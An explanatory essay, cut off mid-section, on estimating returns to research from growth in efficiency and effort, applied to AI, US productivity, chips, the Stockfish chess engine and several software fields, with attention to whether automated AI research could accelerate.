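# Estimating returns to AI research from workforce growth and algorithmic progress

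## How two growth rates yield an estimate of the returns to research

In the economics of innovation, the returns to research effort, usually written r, measure how much technical progress a field gets from additional research. Economists have estimated them for whole economies and for single products such as computer chips. More recently, researchers have begun to estimate them for artificial intelligence because AI systems now do part of the work of AI research. If they come to do all of it, better AI would lead to more research, which would in turn improve AI. Whether that loop speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find, which r measures.

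AI systems improve for two broad reasons. Developers use more computing power ("compute"), and they find better methods, which achieve more with the same compute. Estimating r requires measuring how much the methods have improved and how much work went into improving them.

### Efficiency and effort

The measure of progress is algorithmic efficiency (A), which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines as the inverse of the compute needed to train a model to a given level of capability. If this year's methods produce a model as good as last year's with half the compute, A has doubled.

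The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, shows this on a small scale. Contestants race to train a small language model, about the size of the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, until it predicts text to a fixed standard of accuracy. They all use eight H100 chips, as *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* describes, so shorter runs reflect better methods, not better hardware. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, the record fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.43 minutes in March 2026, so A rose 31-fold on this one task. METR warns that training a model this small probably differs greatly from training one about a thousand times larger.

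Research effort, I, is the work that produced the gain. For the speedrun, one could count the 36 people who set records, but that ignores how long each of them worked and leaves out everyone whose ideas failed. One could instead count hours or experiments, if anyone had recorded them. Most fields offer no better choice, so researchers use whatever proxy someone has recorded, such as authors, papers, staff or tests run. Estimating r requires the proxy's growth rate, so one needs the number active on at least two dates, not just a single total like 36.

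Comparing the two quantities requires converting both to yearly growth rates. The continuous growth rate is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, divided by the doubling time in years. Something that doubles every year grows at a rate of 0.69, and something that doubles every six months at 1.39. If the data give a total gain over a period, the rate is the natural logarithm of the gain divided by the number of years. The speedrun's factor of 31 in 22 months is a rate of about 1.9 a year, or a doubling every four and a half months. Cunningham and colleagues report that the time to train a model at GPT-2's level fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, which is a rate of 0.94, or a doubling roughly every nine months.

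Prices are a poor substitute for compute here because they also reflect cheaper and faster chips. Willison (2026) reproduces a calculation by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which the cost of training a model of GPT-2's quality fell by a factor of 600, from about $43,000 in 2019 to about $73. Although this factor is close to the 700, it doesn't confirm that figure, since part of the fall in cost came from better chips.

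### The Jones law

The equation that connects efficiency to effort comes from the study of economic growth. Many models of the early 1990s implied that an economy with more researchers should grow faster. Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialized countries is inconsistent with this, and proposed a modified model. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write its central equation, the Jones law, as

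(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) I^λ

The left side is the growth rate of efficiency at a given moment. On the right, θ (theta) is a constant that converts units of effort into growth.

The exponent λ (lambda) sets how strongly the growth rate responds when more research is done in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers make it only 41 percent faster, because some of them duplicate or hinder each other's work.

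The exponent β (beta) sets how much harder proportional gains become as efficiency (A) rises. If β is 0, they get no harder. If β is 1, every doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same research staff can achieve.

Suppose that β is 1, that the number of researchers stays constant, and that the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. The second then takes two years and the third takes four. Progress continues but keeps slowing, and only a growing research effort can keep the pace constant.

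Some papers write the same law with a different exponent, φ (phi), where φ = 1 − β. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, explains that φ describes absolute additions to A, while β describes proportional ones. If β is 0.5, for example, φ is also 0.5. Past discoveries then make the next absolute step easier, but not by enough to keep the next ten-percent gain from being harder than the last.

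### Dividing the growth rates

Now suppose that efficiency and effort both grow exponentially at steady rates, g_A and g_I. The left side of the Jones law is then constant, so the right side must be constant too. Its logarithm is

ln θ − β ln A + λ ln I

and a constant has a rate of change of zero. Since ln A rises at the rate g_A and ln I at the rate g_I, it follows that λ g_I = β g_A, or

r = λ/β = g_A/g_I

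So r equals a ratio of two growth rates that people can at least try to measure, even though the model defines it as a ratio of two exponents that nobody can observe directly. Erdil and colleagues call this simple ratio of growth rates the naive method.

If efficiency in a field doubles every year and the number of researchers doubles every two years, the growth rates are 0.69 and 0.35, so r is 2. This can be checked without logarithms, since in two years the number of researchers doubles once and efficiency doubles twice. In general, r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort.

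Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is a real example. According to Jones, chip density has grown at a steady 35 percent a year since the early 1970s, while the research effort behind it rose by a factor of 18. If ideas had not become harder to find, density would have been growing 18 times as fast by the end of the period. Jones derives a β of about 0.2 from the fact that growth stayed steady instead. If λ is 1, the value he assumes for the economy as a whole, r for chips is about 5.

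The method needs very little data, but it cannot separate λ from β. A field with λ at 1 and β at 0.5 has the same r as a field with λ at 0.5 and β at 0.25, though researchers get in each other's way only in the second. Erdil and colleagues calculate that separating the exponents requires the level of efficiency on at least four dates, and more if the data are noisy. The derivation also assumes steady growth, and they find that the simple ratio can be wrong by a factor of three or more when the history is less regular.

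### Why the threshold is 1

An r of 1 becomes important once AI systems do the research themselves. While people do the research, no value of r is special, and a field with an r of 0.5 just progresses more slowly than one with an r of 2 for the same growth in staff.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* sets out the argument. Let A stand for how much research AI systems can do with a given amount of computation, and let c be a fixed stock of hardware to run them on. Total research effort is then I = cA: if the systems become twice as efficient, the same machines do twice as much research. Putting this into the Jones law gives

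(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ c^λ A^(λ−β)

Whether efficiency gains speed up or slow down growth depends on the sign of λ − β. If λ exceeds β, the exponent is positive, and every gain in efficiency raises the growth rate. If β exceeds λ, every gain lowers it. If they are equal, growth is exponential at a constant rate. When β is positive, λ > β is equivalent to r > 1. Above that threshold, the equation gives hyperbolic growth, in which A becomes infinite at a finite date. No real system could do that, so the sensible reading is that progress would accelerate until something outside the equation limited it.

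This argument treats research as only thinking, but AI researchers also need compute for experiments. Epoch AI warns that the model overstates the case for acceleration if better software does not greatly reduce the compute that experiments need. Measurement is also a problem, because the A in I = cA is efficiency in running a model, while much of the available data concern efficiency in training one. The two may well move together, but an r above 1 from training data does not by itself establish that the condition holds.

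The assumption of fixed hardware has the opposite effect, since hardware would probably keep growing. Erdil and colleagues model an economy that reinvests part of its output in capital and whose research effort grows with that capital. In this model, growth accelerates if r + α exceeds 1, where α measures how strongly output responds to capital. If α is 0.4, r only has to exceed 0.6. The threshold of r = 1 therefore applies only when software improves while hardware stays fixed.

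### A worked example of doublings

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate the threshold with a toy model. A fixed set of computers runs one AI system that can do everything a human researcher does. The system writes one research paper a month, and the first two papers double the efficiency of the software. The same computers can then run two such systems, which together write two papers a month. After another doubling, they can run four. These efficiency gains reduce the compute each system needs but don't make it more capable. The systems never duplicate each other's work, so λ is 1.

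We still have to choose how many papers the next doubling needs. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the second needs six, which two systems write in three months, and the third needs 18, which four systems write in four and a half months. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second needs three, which two systems write in a month and a half.

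| | AI systems at work | Work triples each time | Work doubles each time | Work rises by half each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 1 | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months |
| Second doubling | 2 | 6 papers, 3 months | 4 papers, 2 months | 3 papers, 1.5 months |
| Third doubling | 4 | 18 papers, 4.5 months | 8 papers, 2 months | 4.5 papers, 1.125 months |
| Value of r | | 0.63 | 1 | 1.71 |

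In the last column, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. The doubling times, 2 + 1.5 + 1.125 + … months, add up to 8 months, so infinitely many doublings occur within that time. This sum gives the finite date described in the previous section.

Eth and Davidson define r as the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research doubles. Under steady exponential growth, this agrees with the definition based on current research effort, because cumulative research and current effort grow at the same rate. In the slow case, each software doubling takes three times as much research as the one before, so r is ln 2/ln 3, or 0.63. In the fast case, each takes 1.5 times as much, so r is ln 2/ln 1.5, or 1.71.

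Each improvement takes more work than the last in every column, including the one where progress accelerates, so rising difficulty doesn't necessarily slow progress. The workforce in the toy model doubles at every step, so progress slows only if the work required more than doubles. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) also distinguishes between the work an improvement requires and the calendar time it takes.

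### Speed and duration

Within the model, whether r is above or below 1 determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but not how fast it is when full automation begins. Eth and Davidson consider a case where r is 0.7 and software first doubles in a month. Each later doubling takes about 35 percent longer than the one before, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. This is a fizzle by definition, but software still improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year. They compare that, very roughly, with the present yearly pace of AI progress from software and hardware together. If r is 3 and the first doubling again takes a month, the next three take 19, 12 and 7.6 days.

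The value of r also does not determine when an acceleration would happen. If I = cA, the equation gives infinite growth after 1/((λ − β)g) years, where g is the initial growth rate. This date depends on the difference between λ and β, whereas r is only their ratio. Suppose efficiency initially doubles once a year in both of the earlier example fields, which each have an r of 2. Infinite growth is then 2.9 years away in the field where λ is 1 and β is 0.5, and 5.8 years away in the one where λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25. An estimate from two growth rates cannot distinguish these cases, however good the data.

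An estimate of r does not show how long an acceleration would last, because r can change. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the exponents can change as research runs into bottlenecks, so a process that sustains itself now may later stop doing so. Eth and Davidson expect r to fall to zero eventually, since there must be some limit to what fixed hardware can do, but they are very uncertain how far away that limit is. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) therefore treat r as only one of their inputs, alongside the initial speed-up from automation, the distance to the limits of software and the diminishing returns to researchers working in parallel.

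## Two cases with long data series: the US economy and a chess engine

Separating λ from β requires many observations of both efficiency and effort, which few fields have. Erdil and colleagues studied two cases that do, the US economy and Stockfish, a free and very strong chess program. The US data are yearly figures from 1948 to 2014, which other economists had already used to estimate r. The Stockfish data include 255 measurements of the program's progress and a daily count of the tests run to improve it.

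### From research spending to researchers

The figures for the economy come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), which examines whether a constant number of researchers can sustain constant growth. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) set out the method in a working paper of the same title. Their A is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of economic output that labor and capital inputs do not explain.

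Nobody keeps a list of everyone whose research raises TFP, so Bloom and colleagues estimate the number of researchers from spending. They start with investment in "intellectual property products" in the national accounts, which is mostly research and development but also includes software, books, music and films. They divide this sum by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. The result, the "effective number of researchers", is how many such graduates the money could have hired. If a company spends $20 million on research when a graduate earns $100,000, it has 200 effective researchers. If its spending and graduate pay both double, it still has 200.

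By this measure, US research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while TFP growth fell by almost half.

The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, points out that the measure is not a headcount, because research budgets also pay for equipment and materials. This leads to the objection that the measure leaves out research capital. The blog Nintil raises this objection for semiconductors, where much of the research budget plausibly goes to capital, and notes that Bloom and colleagues have an answer.

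Their answer is a short derivation. Suppose that research spending of every kind, R, produces ideas, so that dA/dt = αR, where α is a constant. Dividing by A, and then multiplying and dividing by the wage w, gives

(1/A)(dA/dt) = (αw/A) × (R/w)

In standard growth models, wages rise at the same rate as productivity over the long run, so w/A is constant. The last term, R/w, is the effective number of researchers. If ideas were not getting harder to find, a constant R/w would therefore give constant growth, even though part of R is spent on machines.

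The method counts capital by treating a machine as equivalent to the salaries the same money would pay. When equipment becomes much cheaper relative to wages, as computers have, the same spending buys far more of it, and the measure leaves out that increase. True effort would then have grown faster than measured effort, and the true r would be lower than the estimate.

### Computer chips and the question of talent

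Bloom and colleagues apply the same method to Moore's Law, using the research budgets of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 semiconductor equipment makers. Their calculation gives the 18-fold rise in research effort that puts r for chips at about 5.

The factor of 18 depends on which research is counted. A company like Intel also does research unrelated to density. Semiconductors made up 75 percent of its patents in 1970 but only 8 percent in 2010. A narrower measure weights each company's budget by the share of its patents in semiconductors. Dividing the 35 percent yearly growth in density by the growth of each measure gives the following values of r.

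| Research counted, 1971–2014 | Increase in effort | Yearly growth of effort | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main measure | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| Weighted by semiconductor patents | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.3 |
| Broad, with less weight on conglomerates | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Intel alone, weighted by patents | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |

The Intel figure mostly reflects a young company's growth, since Intel did only 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971. The other three measures are all defensible, but they give values of r from 4.6 to 7.3. Research got harder on every measure, but the size of the increase depends on which measure is used, and the data can't show which is best.

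Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object that even a perfect record of spending would not measure research labor, because researchers differ so much in talent. Bloom and colleagues had already argued that if the industry runs out of talented people and hires weaker ones, the newcomers will earn less and so add less to the measured effort.

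This works only if pay is proportional to talent, and Guzey and colleagues argue that it is far from proportional. William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, was the best-paid researcher at the laboratory he founded in 1956. He earned $30,000, and the worst-paid researcher earned $6,000. Guzey and colleagues then imagine that ten exceptional people produce all the progress in chips until Google hires them away. The chip companies replace them with 1,000 ordinary researchers at a fifth of the salary. Measured effort rises 20-fold, although the industry may be no better at finding ideas.

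In 2014, the broad measure also included about 102,000 effective researchers from Qualcomm, Broadcom and Nvidia. Their inclusion is doubtful because all three companies design chips but leave the manufacturing to others.

Guzey and colleagues then test how easily the trend could disappear. Weighting by patents cuts the 18-fold increase to eightfold. They assume that half of the remaining semiconductor research is about things other than density, such as sensors and solar cells, which leaves a fourfold increase. A slight fall in the average researcher's talent, from the top 0.25 percent of the population to the top 0.75 percent, could account for the rest. They present this as a hypothetical exercise and consider it implausible that the number of researchers needed has stayed constant.

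Bloom and colleagues point to that implausibility in a reply printed with the essay. They write that their finding could be wrong only if the world had as many researchers of constant quality working on Moore's Law in 1975 as in 2005. This is a good defense of the direction of the trend, but it gives much less support to their estimate of r, which depends on the trend's size. If effort rose only fourfold, r for chips would be about 11 instead of 5. A decline in talent biases the estimate of r downward and cheaper equipment biases it upward, but nobody has measured either well enough to say which matters more.

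### The estimate for the whole economy

Bloom and colleagues estimate a β of 3.1 for the US economy in their published article, according to Erdil and colleagues. With λ at 1, r is about 0.32, so doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25 percent. The 2017 version had a β of 3.4, which gives an r of 0.29. Research productivity is falling fast enough that the US has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant.

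Assuming a λ of 1 makes little difference to r. Bloom and colleagues also ran their 2017 calculation with λ at 0.75. The implied β drops to about 2.6, so r is still just under 0.3.

Erdil and colleagues first checked the result with the simple ratio. Between 1948 and 2014, TFP grew by 1.41 percent a year and research effort by 5.15 percent, so r is 1.41/5.15, or 0.27. They then estimated λ and β separately by maximum likelihood, which finds the parameter values that make the observed data most probable.

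The plain Jones law cannot be used this way, because it predicts a smooth curve and real productivity moves up and down. Erdil and colleagues therefore add random variation to it. In their version, a year in which I^λ is twice as high counts as two years, both for the expected progress and for the random movements around it. For any candidate values of λ, β and the other parameters, a program can calculate how probable each year's change in TFP was, given the starting level and that year's research. Multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole series, and the program searches for the values that make it largest.

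A linear regression would be simpler, but it can't be used here. It requires the logarithm of the growth rate, which is undefined when growth is negative, and TFP fell between 1976 and 1983.

The best fit has λ = 1.33 and β = 5.42, which gives r = 0.245. Taken at face value, this confirms the low estimates, but the exponents are very uncertain, with standard errors of 0.82 for λ and 2.51 for β.

### Why 67 years of data are worth about three

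Productivity and research effort rose together, with a correlation of 0.974, and this collinearity makes λ and β hard to estimate separately. Suppose the logarithm of effort had risen exactly four times as fast as the logarithm of TFP. A λ of 1 and a β of 4 would then predict constant growth, because rising effort would exactly offset rising difficulty. So would a λ of 2 and a β of 8, or a value of 0 for both, in which case productivity would grow regardless of research effort. Only periods when the two series depart from their common trend can distinguish these cases.

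As a rule of thumb, Erdil and colleagues multiply the number of observations by (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation, to estimate how many effectively help to separate the exponents. With ρ at 0.974, that factor is about 0.05, so 67 yearly values count as only about three. More decades of equally steady growth would barely improve the estimates.

This problem does not affect the ratio of the exponents, r, which is 0.25 for every pair in the example except the two zeros. To see how much the estimates vary, Erdil and colleagues repeated the fit 100 times with a bootstrap, a method that approximates new samples from the existing data. In six of these runs λ was negative, which would mean that more research slows progress. Without those runs, the median r is 0.251 with a standard error of 0.056. Including them makes the standard error far larger, because r is then a ratio of two numbers that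 can each come close to zero.

To test whether research effort has any effect, they compared the best fit with the best fit in which λ is fixed at 0. If effort had no effect, chance alone would produce an improvement in fit this large about 13 percent of the time (p = 0.13), so they cannot reject a λ of 0 at the usual 5 percent level. They conclude that anyone who believes that more researchers drove US productivity must have reasons from outside this dataset.

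There is reason to think research raised US productivity, since it would be odd if it had contributed nothing to the technology of the past 70 years. But the spending counted here may not have driven the measured productivity growth. US companies also use ideas from foreign laboratories, for example, and the spending figures include the cost of making films.

TFP is just as questionable a measure of technology. Guzey and colleagues point out that it fell by about 2 percent in the US between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970. Recessions and badly allocated resources can apparently outweigh technical progress for decades, and the statistics barely count free services such as Wikipedia. Bloom and colleagues accept that some TFP growth may come from better allocation, but argue that their trend is too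 large for reasonable corrections to overturn. As with chips, this argument supports the claim that growth is getting harder to sustain more than it supports a particular value of r. The true r is higher than 0.25 if much technical progress goes unrecorded, and lower if better allocation explains much of the recorded growth.

Patents offer another way to measure research output. *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, presents a study that follows the patents of US firms over 45 years. The study finds that firms now obtain more patents per unit of research than they used to, and that the link between a firm's growth in patents and its growth in labor productivity has stayed fairly steady. This challenges the title of the paper by Bloom and colleagues more than it challenges their r, which concerns productivity rather than the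 number of inventions. However, Erdil and colleagues warn that changes in patent law can affect the number of patents even when research stays the same.

### Chess ratings as a measure of efficiency

Stockfish avoids several of these difficulties. It does one thing, its developers measure how well it does it, and they record what they tried.

Chess players and programs have Elo ratings, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a match. The engine's developers estimate how many Elo points each new version gains over earlier ones, and they have also measured how many points the program gains from more computing time alone. Erdil and colleagues combine the two to convert Elo gains into efficiency gains. A gain of ΔE points multiplies efficiency by exp(ΔE/143), so a gain of about 99 points doubles it, meaning that the new version can match the old one with half the computing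 time.

Erdil and colleagues measure effort by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the distributed platform where the project tries out changes that developers propose. The test counts are public and exist for every day, whereas nobody recorded how many hours the contributors worked. A test is a reasonable unit of research because each one is an attempt at an improvement, whether or not it succeeds. As alternatives, they mention the number of people working on the leading chess engines or the number of researchers working on game-playing programs worldwide. In a young field, the narrower count can grow much faster than the broader one because it starts from a lower base, and it would then give a lower r.

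Stockfish's efficiency rose unevenly between 2013 and 2024, with a large jump in 2020, when the developers introduced a small neural network to judge positions. The model for the US economy includes only small random movements, so a jump of this size would be almost impossible under it and could distort the other estimates. Erdil and colleagues therefore allow sudden upward jumps in the model for Stockfish, but jumps as large as the one in 2020 are still rare in simulations of the fitted model.

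### Results for Stockfish

The exponents come out much more clearly than for the US economy, mainly because tests and efficiency did not rise in such close step.

| | US economy, 1948–2014 | Stockfish, 2013–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of effort | Research spending divided by wages | Fishtest tests per day |
| λ (standard error) | 1.33 (0.82) | 0.392 (0.079) |
| β (standard error) | 5.42 (2.51) | 0.476 (0.066) |
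| r from maximum likelihood | 0.245 | 0.825 |
| r from the simple ratio | 0.27 | 2.4 |
| p-value for an effect of effort | 0.13 | 0.004 |

With a λ of 0.392, doubling the number of tests speeds up progress by only 31 percent. With a β of 0.476, each doubling of efficiency slows progress by 28 percent if the number of tests stays the same. Because r is just below 1, the two effects nearly cancel when efficiency and tests both double, and progress slows by about 6 percent.

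The standard error of r is 0.15, so the estimate is a little more than one standard error below the threshold of 1. Epoch AI calls this weak evidence against self-sustaining acceleration, if AI research resembles work on chess engines.

The evidence that testing matters at all is stronger for the chess engine (p = 0.004) than for the US economy. Erdil and colleagues also fitted two models, one in which testing matters and one in which it doesn't, to the first 80 percent of the data and used them to predict the rest. The remaining data were about 16 times as probable under the model in which testing matters, which they regard as a slight advantage. They chose the 80 percent mark so that the 2020 jump would fall in the first part, because with an earlier cut-off the comparison would have depended mainly on which model happened to allow for large jumps.

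### Why the simple ratio is wrong here

Efficiency grew at 55 percent a year and the number of tests at 23 percent, so the simple ratio is 0.55/0.23, or 2.4. That is almost three times the maximum-likelihood estimate, which is below 1.

The simple ratio assumes that efficiency grows steadily at r times the growth rate of effort. If r is 0.825 and tests grow at 23 percent a year, the steady rate is 19 percent. Stockfish's efficiency grew at an average of 55 percent, nearly three times that, so under the fitted law its growth had to be slowing. The law implies that the growth rate of efficiency changes at a proportional rate of λg_I − βg_A. At the average rates this is 0.392 × 0.23 − 0.476 × 0.55, or −0.17, so the growth rate falls by about 17 percent a year.

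In a smoothed version of this history, tests grow by a steady 23 percent a year for ten years, efficiency grows by an average of 55 percent a year, and there is no jump. The fitted exponents then imply that efficiency grows at about 160 percent a year at the start and about 30 percent at the end. Much of the average comes from the early years, when improvements were easy to find, so dividing the average by the growth in testing makes testing look far more productive than it was.

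Erdil and colleagues show that the simple ratio also comes close to r without steady growth, provided that effort keeps rising and λ is large. In that case, the most recent research is also the most intense and accounts for nearly all of the progress, so the level of efficiency follows the level of effort. Stockfish's λ of 0.392 is far too small for this. A day with ten times as many tests contributes only about 2.5 times as much, so the early years, which had fewer tests, still make up a large share of the total.

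The two US series grew so steadily that the simple ratio, 0.27, almost matches the more careful estimate, but the same steadiness makes it impossible to separate λ from β. Stockfish's history is irregular enough to estimate the two exponents separately, though this irregularity also makes the simple ratio unreliable. Someone who has only two growth rates cannot tell whether the underlying series were steady enough for the ratio to be accurate.

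All of this, including the claim that 2.4 is almost three times too high, assumes that the fitted model is right. Erdil and colleagues report that the assumed form of the random variation can change the estimates of λ, β and r substantially. The standard error of 0.15 does not include that uncertainty.

### What the number of tests depends on

The model assumes that the number of tests affects progress but that progress doesn't affect the number of tests. But people may run more tests when the work looks promising. If a new idea such as the neural network attracts developers, tests and progress will rise together even if the extra tests achieve little, and the estimate of λ will be too high. If developers instead test more when improvements have become scarce, heavy testing will coincide with slow progress, and the estimate will be too low.

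Economists call this problem endogeneity. The usual remedy is to find an instrument, something that affects progress only by changing the amount of research. Power failures that took many of the testing machines offline for a month would work if they happened often enough. Erdil and colleagues looked for an instrument but did not find one they trusted. They accept that endogeneity could overturn their finding that testing has a significant effect. Endogeneity could also be a problem for the US figures, but the effect there was not significant to begin with.

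A second difficulty, which matters more for automated research, is that each test requires both a person to propose a change and computers to try it. If Fishtest gains more or faster machines, the developers can try more variants of the same idea, and measured effort rises without additional human work. The 0.825 is therefore the return to people and computation together. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have historically improved at similarly rapid rates, perhaps because better hardware lets researchers explore more complex ideas.

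The argument for self-sustaining acceleration holds hardware fixed, so it depends on the return to research labor alone. Suppose, for illustration, that developers' work and computation contribute equally, so that effort is the square root of their product. Doubling the developers' work on the same machines would then raise effort by only 41 percent, and the relevant r would be about 0.41 instead of 0.825. The true split for Stockfish is unknown because a count of tests combines the two.

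## Four software fields measured by counting authors

Few fields have records as detailed as Stockfish's. Usually the only information is an estimate of how much the software improved over a decade or two. Erdil and colleagues estimate r for four such fields. Computer vision software recognizes what an image shows. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. A SAT solver looks for a way to make a logical formula true, or proves that there is none. Linear programming finds the best solution to problems such as planning the cheapest deliveries, where costs and limits are all proportional to the quantities involved.

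The estimate for each field combines the doubling time of efficiency, taken from an earlier study, with growth in the number of people who publish on the subject.

### How fast the software improved

The nine-month doubling time for computer vision comes from Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022). They collected 124 models tested on ImageNet, a standard image-classification dataset, and fitted a formula that predicts a model's accuracy from its training compute, the number of training images and the year. If a later model is more accurate than an earlier one with the same compute and data, they attribute the difference to better methods. In the fitted formula, a year of better methods raises accuracy about as much as a 2.7-fold increase in compute. The doubling time averages 8.95 months over many resampled versions of the data, with a 95 percent interval from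 3.6 to 25 months.

An earlier study, Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), found a slower rate. It measured how much compute it takes to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 the compute needed had fallen 44-fold, so efficiency had doubled every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu object that this method depends heavily on the chosen level of accuracy. In their own model, the compute needed for 60 percent accuracy halves every 7.7 months, but the compute needed for 88 percent halves every three weeks, because early methods could hardly have reached that level with any amount of compute. They think a standard as easy as AlexNet's makes progress look too slow.

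For reinforcement learning, the measure is sample efficiency, meaning how little experience a system needs to reach a given score. In *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, Dorner (2021) used published training curves to find how many frames of play each system needed to match DQN, a system from 2015, on 57 Atari video games. The best sample efficiency had a doubling time of 11 months. The doubling time is 18 months if the systems have to match C51, a stronger system from 2017, and it ranges from about 4 to 24 months on simulated control tasks. Progress was uneven, with almost none in 2016.

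The linear programming figure has a firmer basis because Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, ran old and new solvers on the same computer. For each problem, they compared the fastest solver from around 2001 with the fastest from 2020. The 2020 solvers were about nine times faster on average, equivalent to doubling in speed every 6.3 years over 20 years. For mixed-integer problems, where some quantities must be whole numbers, the gain was about 50-fold, or a doubling every 3.5 years.

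The speed-up varies widely between problems, so these averages depend on which problems the test includes. Leaving out more of the easy ones raises the average. The new solvers could also use eight processor cores at once, while most of the old ones could use only one, so part of the ninefold gain comes from exploiting newer hardware. In 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used graphics processors, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that solvers now use them increasingly effectively.

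### A doubling time inferred from one sentence

The two-year doubling time for SAT solvers is based on how many problems solvers could solve within a time limit, not on a measurement of speed. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compared solvers from 1996 to 2003 running on a 2019 computer with solvers from 2016 to 2019 running on a 1999 computer. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The best old solver on the new computer solved 93, and the best new solver on the old computer solved 106.

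Fichte and colleagues conclude in their abstract that algorithms have had "at least as much impact" as hardware. Erdil and colleagues combine this conclusion with Moore's Law. If hardware efficiency doubles every two years and algorithms have contributed about as much, algorithmic efficiency also doubles every two years.

Both steps are questionable. "At least as much" only sets a lower limit, and solving 106 problems instead of 93 is weak evidence of how many times faster one team was. The hardware figure is probably too high. Doubling every two years would make computers about 1,000 times faster over two decades, but when Koch and colleagues ran the same old linear programming code on a Pentium III from around 2000 and on a processor from 2019, the newer processor was only about 20 times faster. Moore's Law describes the number of transistors on a chip, and a program that uses one core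 gets little benefit from many of those transistors. SAT solvers may have gained more from new hardware than linear programming did, but a 1,000-fold gain seems unlikely for the single-core solvers in the contest.

### What the author counts include

To measure effort, Erdil and colleagues count unique authors across papers with a given label in OpenAlex, a free database that labels scholarly publications by concept. The labels for three of the fields are "reinforcement learning", "boolean satisfiability problem" and "linear programming". For computer vision, a paper needs both the "computer vision" label and the "deep learning" label, which refers to methods that use neural networks with many layers.

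Dividing a field's efficiency growth rate by its reported simple ratio gives the growth rate of its author count.

| | Period | Efficiency doubles every | Growth rate of efficiency | Simple ratio | Implied growth rate of authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 0.92 | 1.45 | 0.64 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 0.76 | 1.66 | 0.46 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 0.35 | 4.17 | 0.08 |
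| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 0.11 | 1.51 | 0.07 |

The number of authors in computer vision doubled every 13 months, a nearly 600-fold increase in ten years. In linear programming, the number took more than nine years to double. The two fields have almost the same simple ratio because authors and efficiency both grew more than eight times as fast in vision.

Much of the increase in vision authors comes from the choice of labels used to count them. Deep learning was a small part of computer vision in 2012 and later took over most of the field, so people who had worked on vision for years entered the count when they switched to it. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, ten of whom use deep learning, and a decade later has 3,000, all of whom use it. The narrow count, which includes only deep learning researchers, rises 300-fold, while the broad count of all researchers rises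 threefold. If efficiency grows as fast as it did in vision, r is 1.6 by the narrow count and 8.4 by the broad one.

The narrow count is right if earlier work on other methods did nothing to make neural networks more efficient. If some of it helped, for example by producing better datasets or tests, the narrow count makes the estimate of r too low.

The label for reinforcement learning has no such restriction, even though the efficiency data cover only systems that use deep learning. The count therefore includes people who worked on older methods, and it probably grew more slowly than the number who worked on deep learning. If that number had grown as fast as the count in vision, the simple ratio would be 1.2 instead of 1.66. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that their results are sensitive to the choice of effort measure and say they have too little data to compare the alternatives.

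In the two older fields, the bigger problem is that the labels may lead us to count the wrong people. Many papers about linear programming apply it to a practical problem without improving the solvers. The fastest solvers are commercial products, and Koch and colleagues note that outsiders don't know exactly which features the companies added. Their developers may publish little of their work, and it is hard to guess whether the number of these developers grew faster or slower than the number of authors.

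An author count also leaves out the computers the authors use. Dorner found that the most ambitious Atari projects increased the number of frames per game from 200 million to 90 billion within about five years, doubling it every seven months. These figures are for final training runs, not experiments, but they suggest that researchers could try out far more than before. Suppose that compute for experiments grew at the same pace, and that research effort is the square root of the product of people and compute. Effort then grew at a rate of 0.82 a year instead of 0.46, and the simple ratio falls from 1.66 to 0.92. The return to additional people with a fixed amount of compute would be half of 0.92, or 0.46.

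### Updating on a single data point

Erdil and colleagues fit these fields with a version of the Jones law that has four unknowns: λ, β, the constant θ and the size of the random variation. For each field they have only one observation of progress, the total gain in efficiency over the period. Countless combinations of the four unknowns fit that observation equally well, so maximum likelihood does not give a unique estimate.

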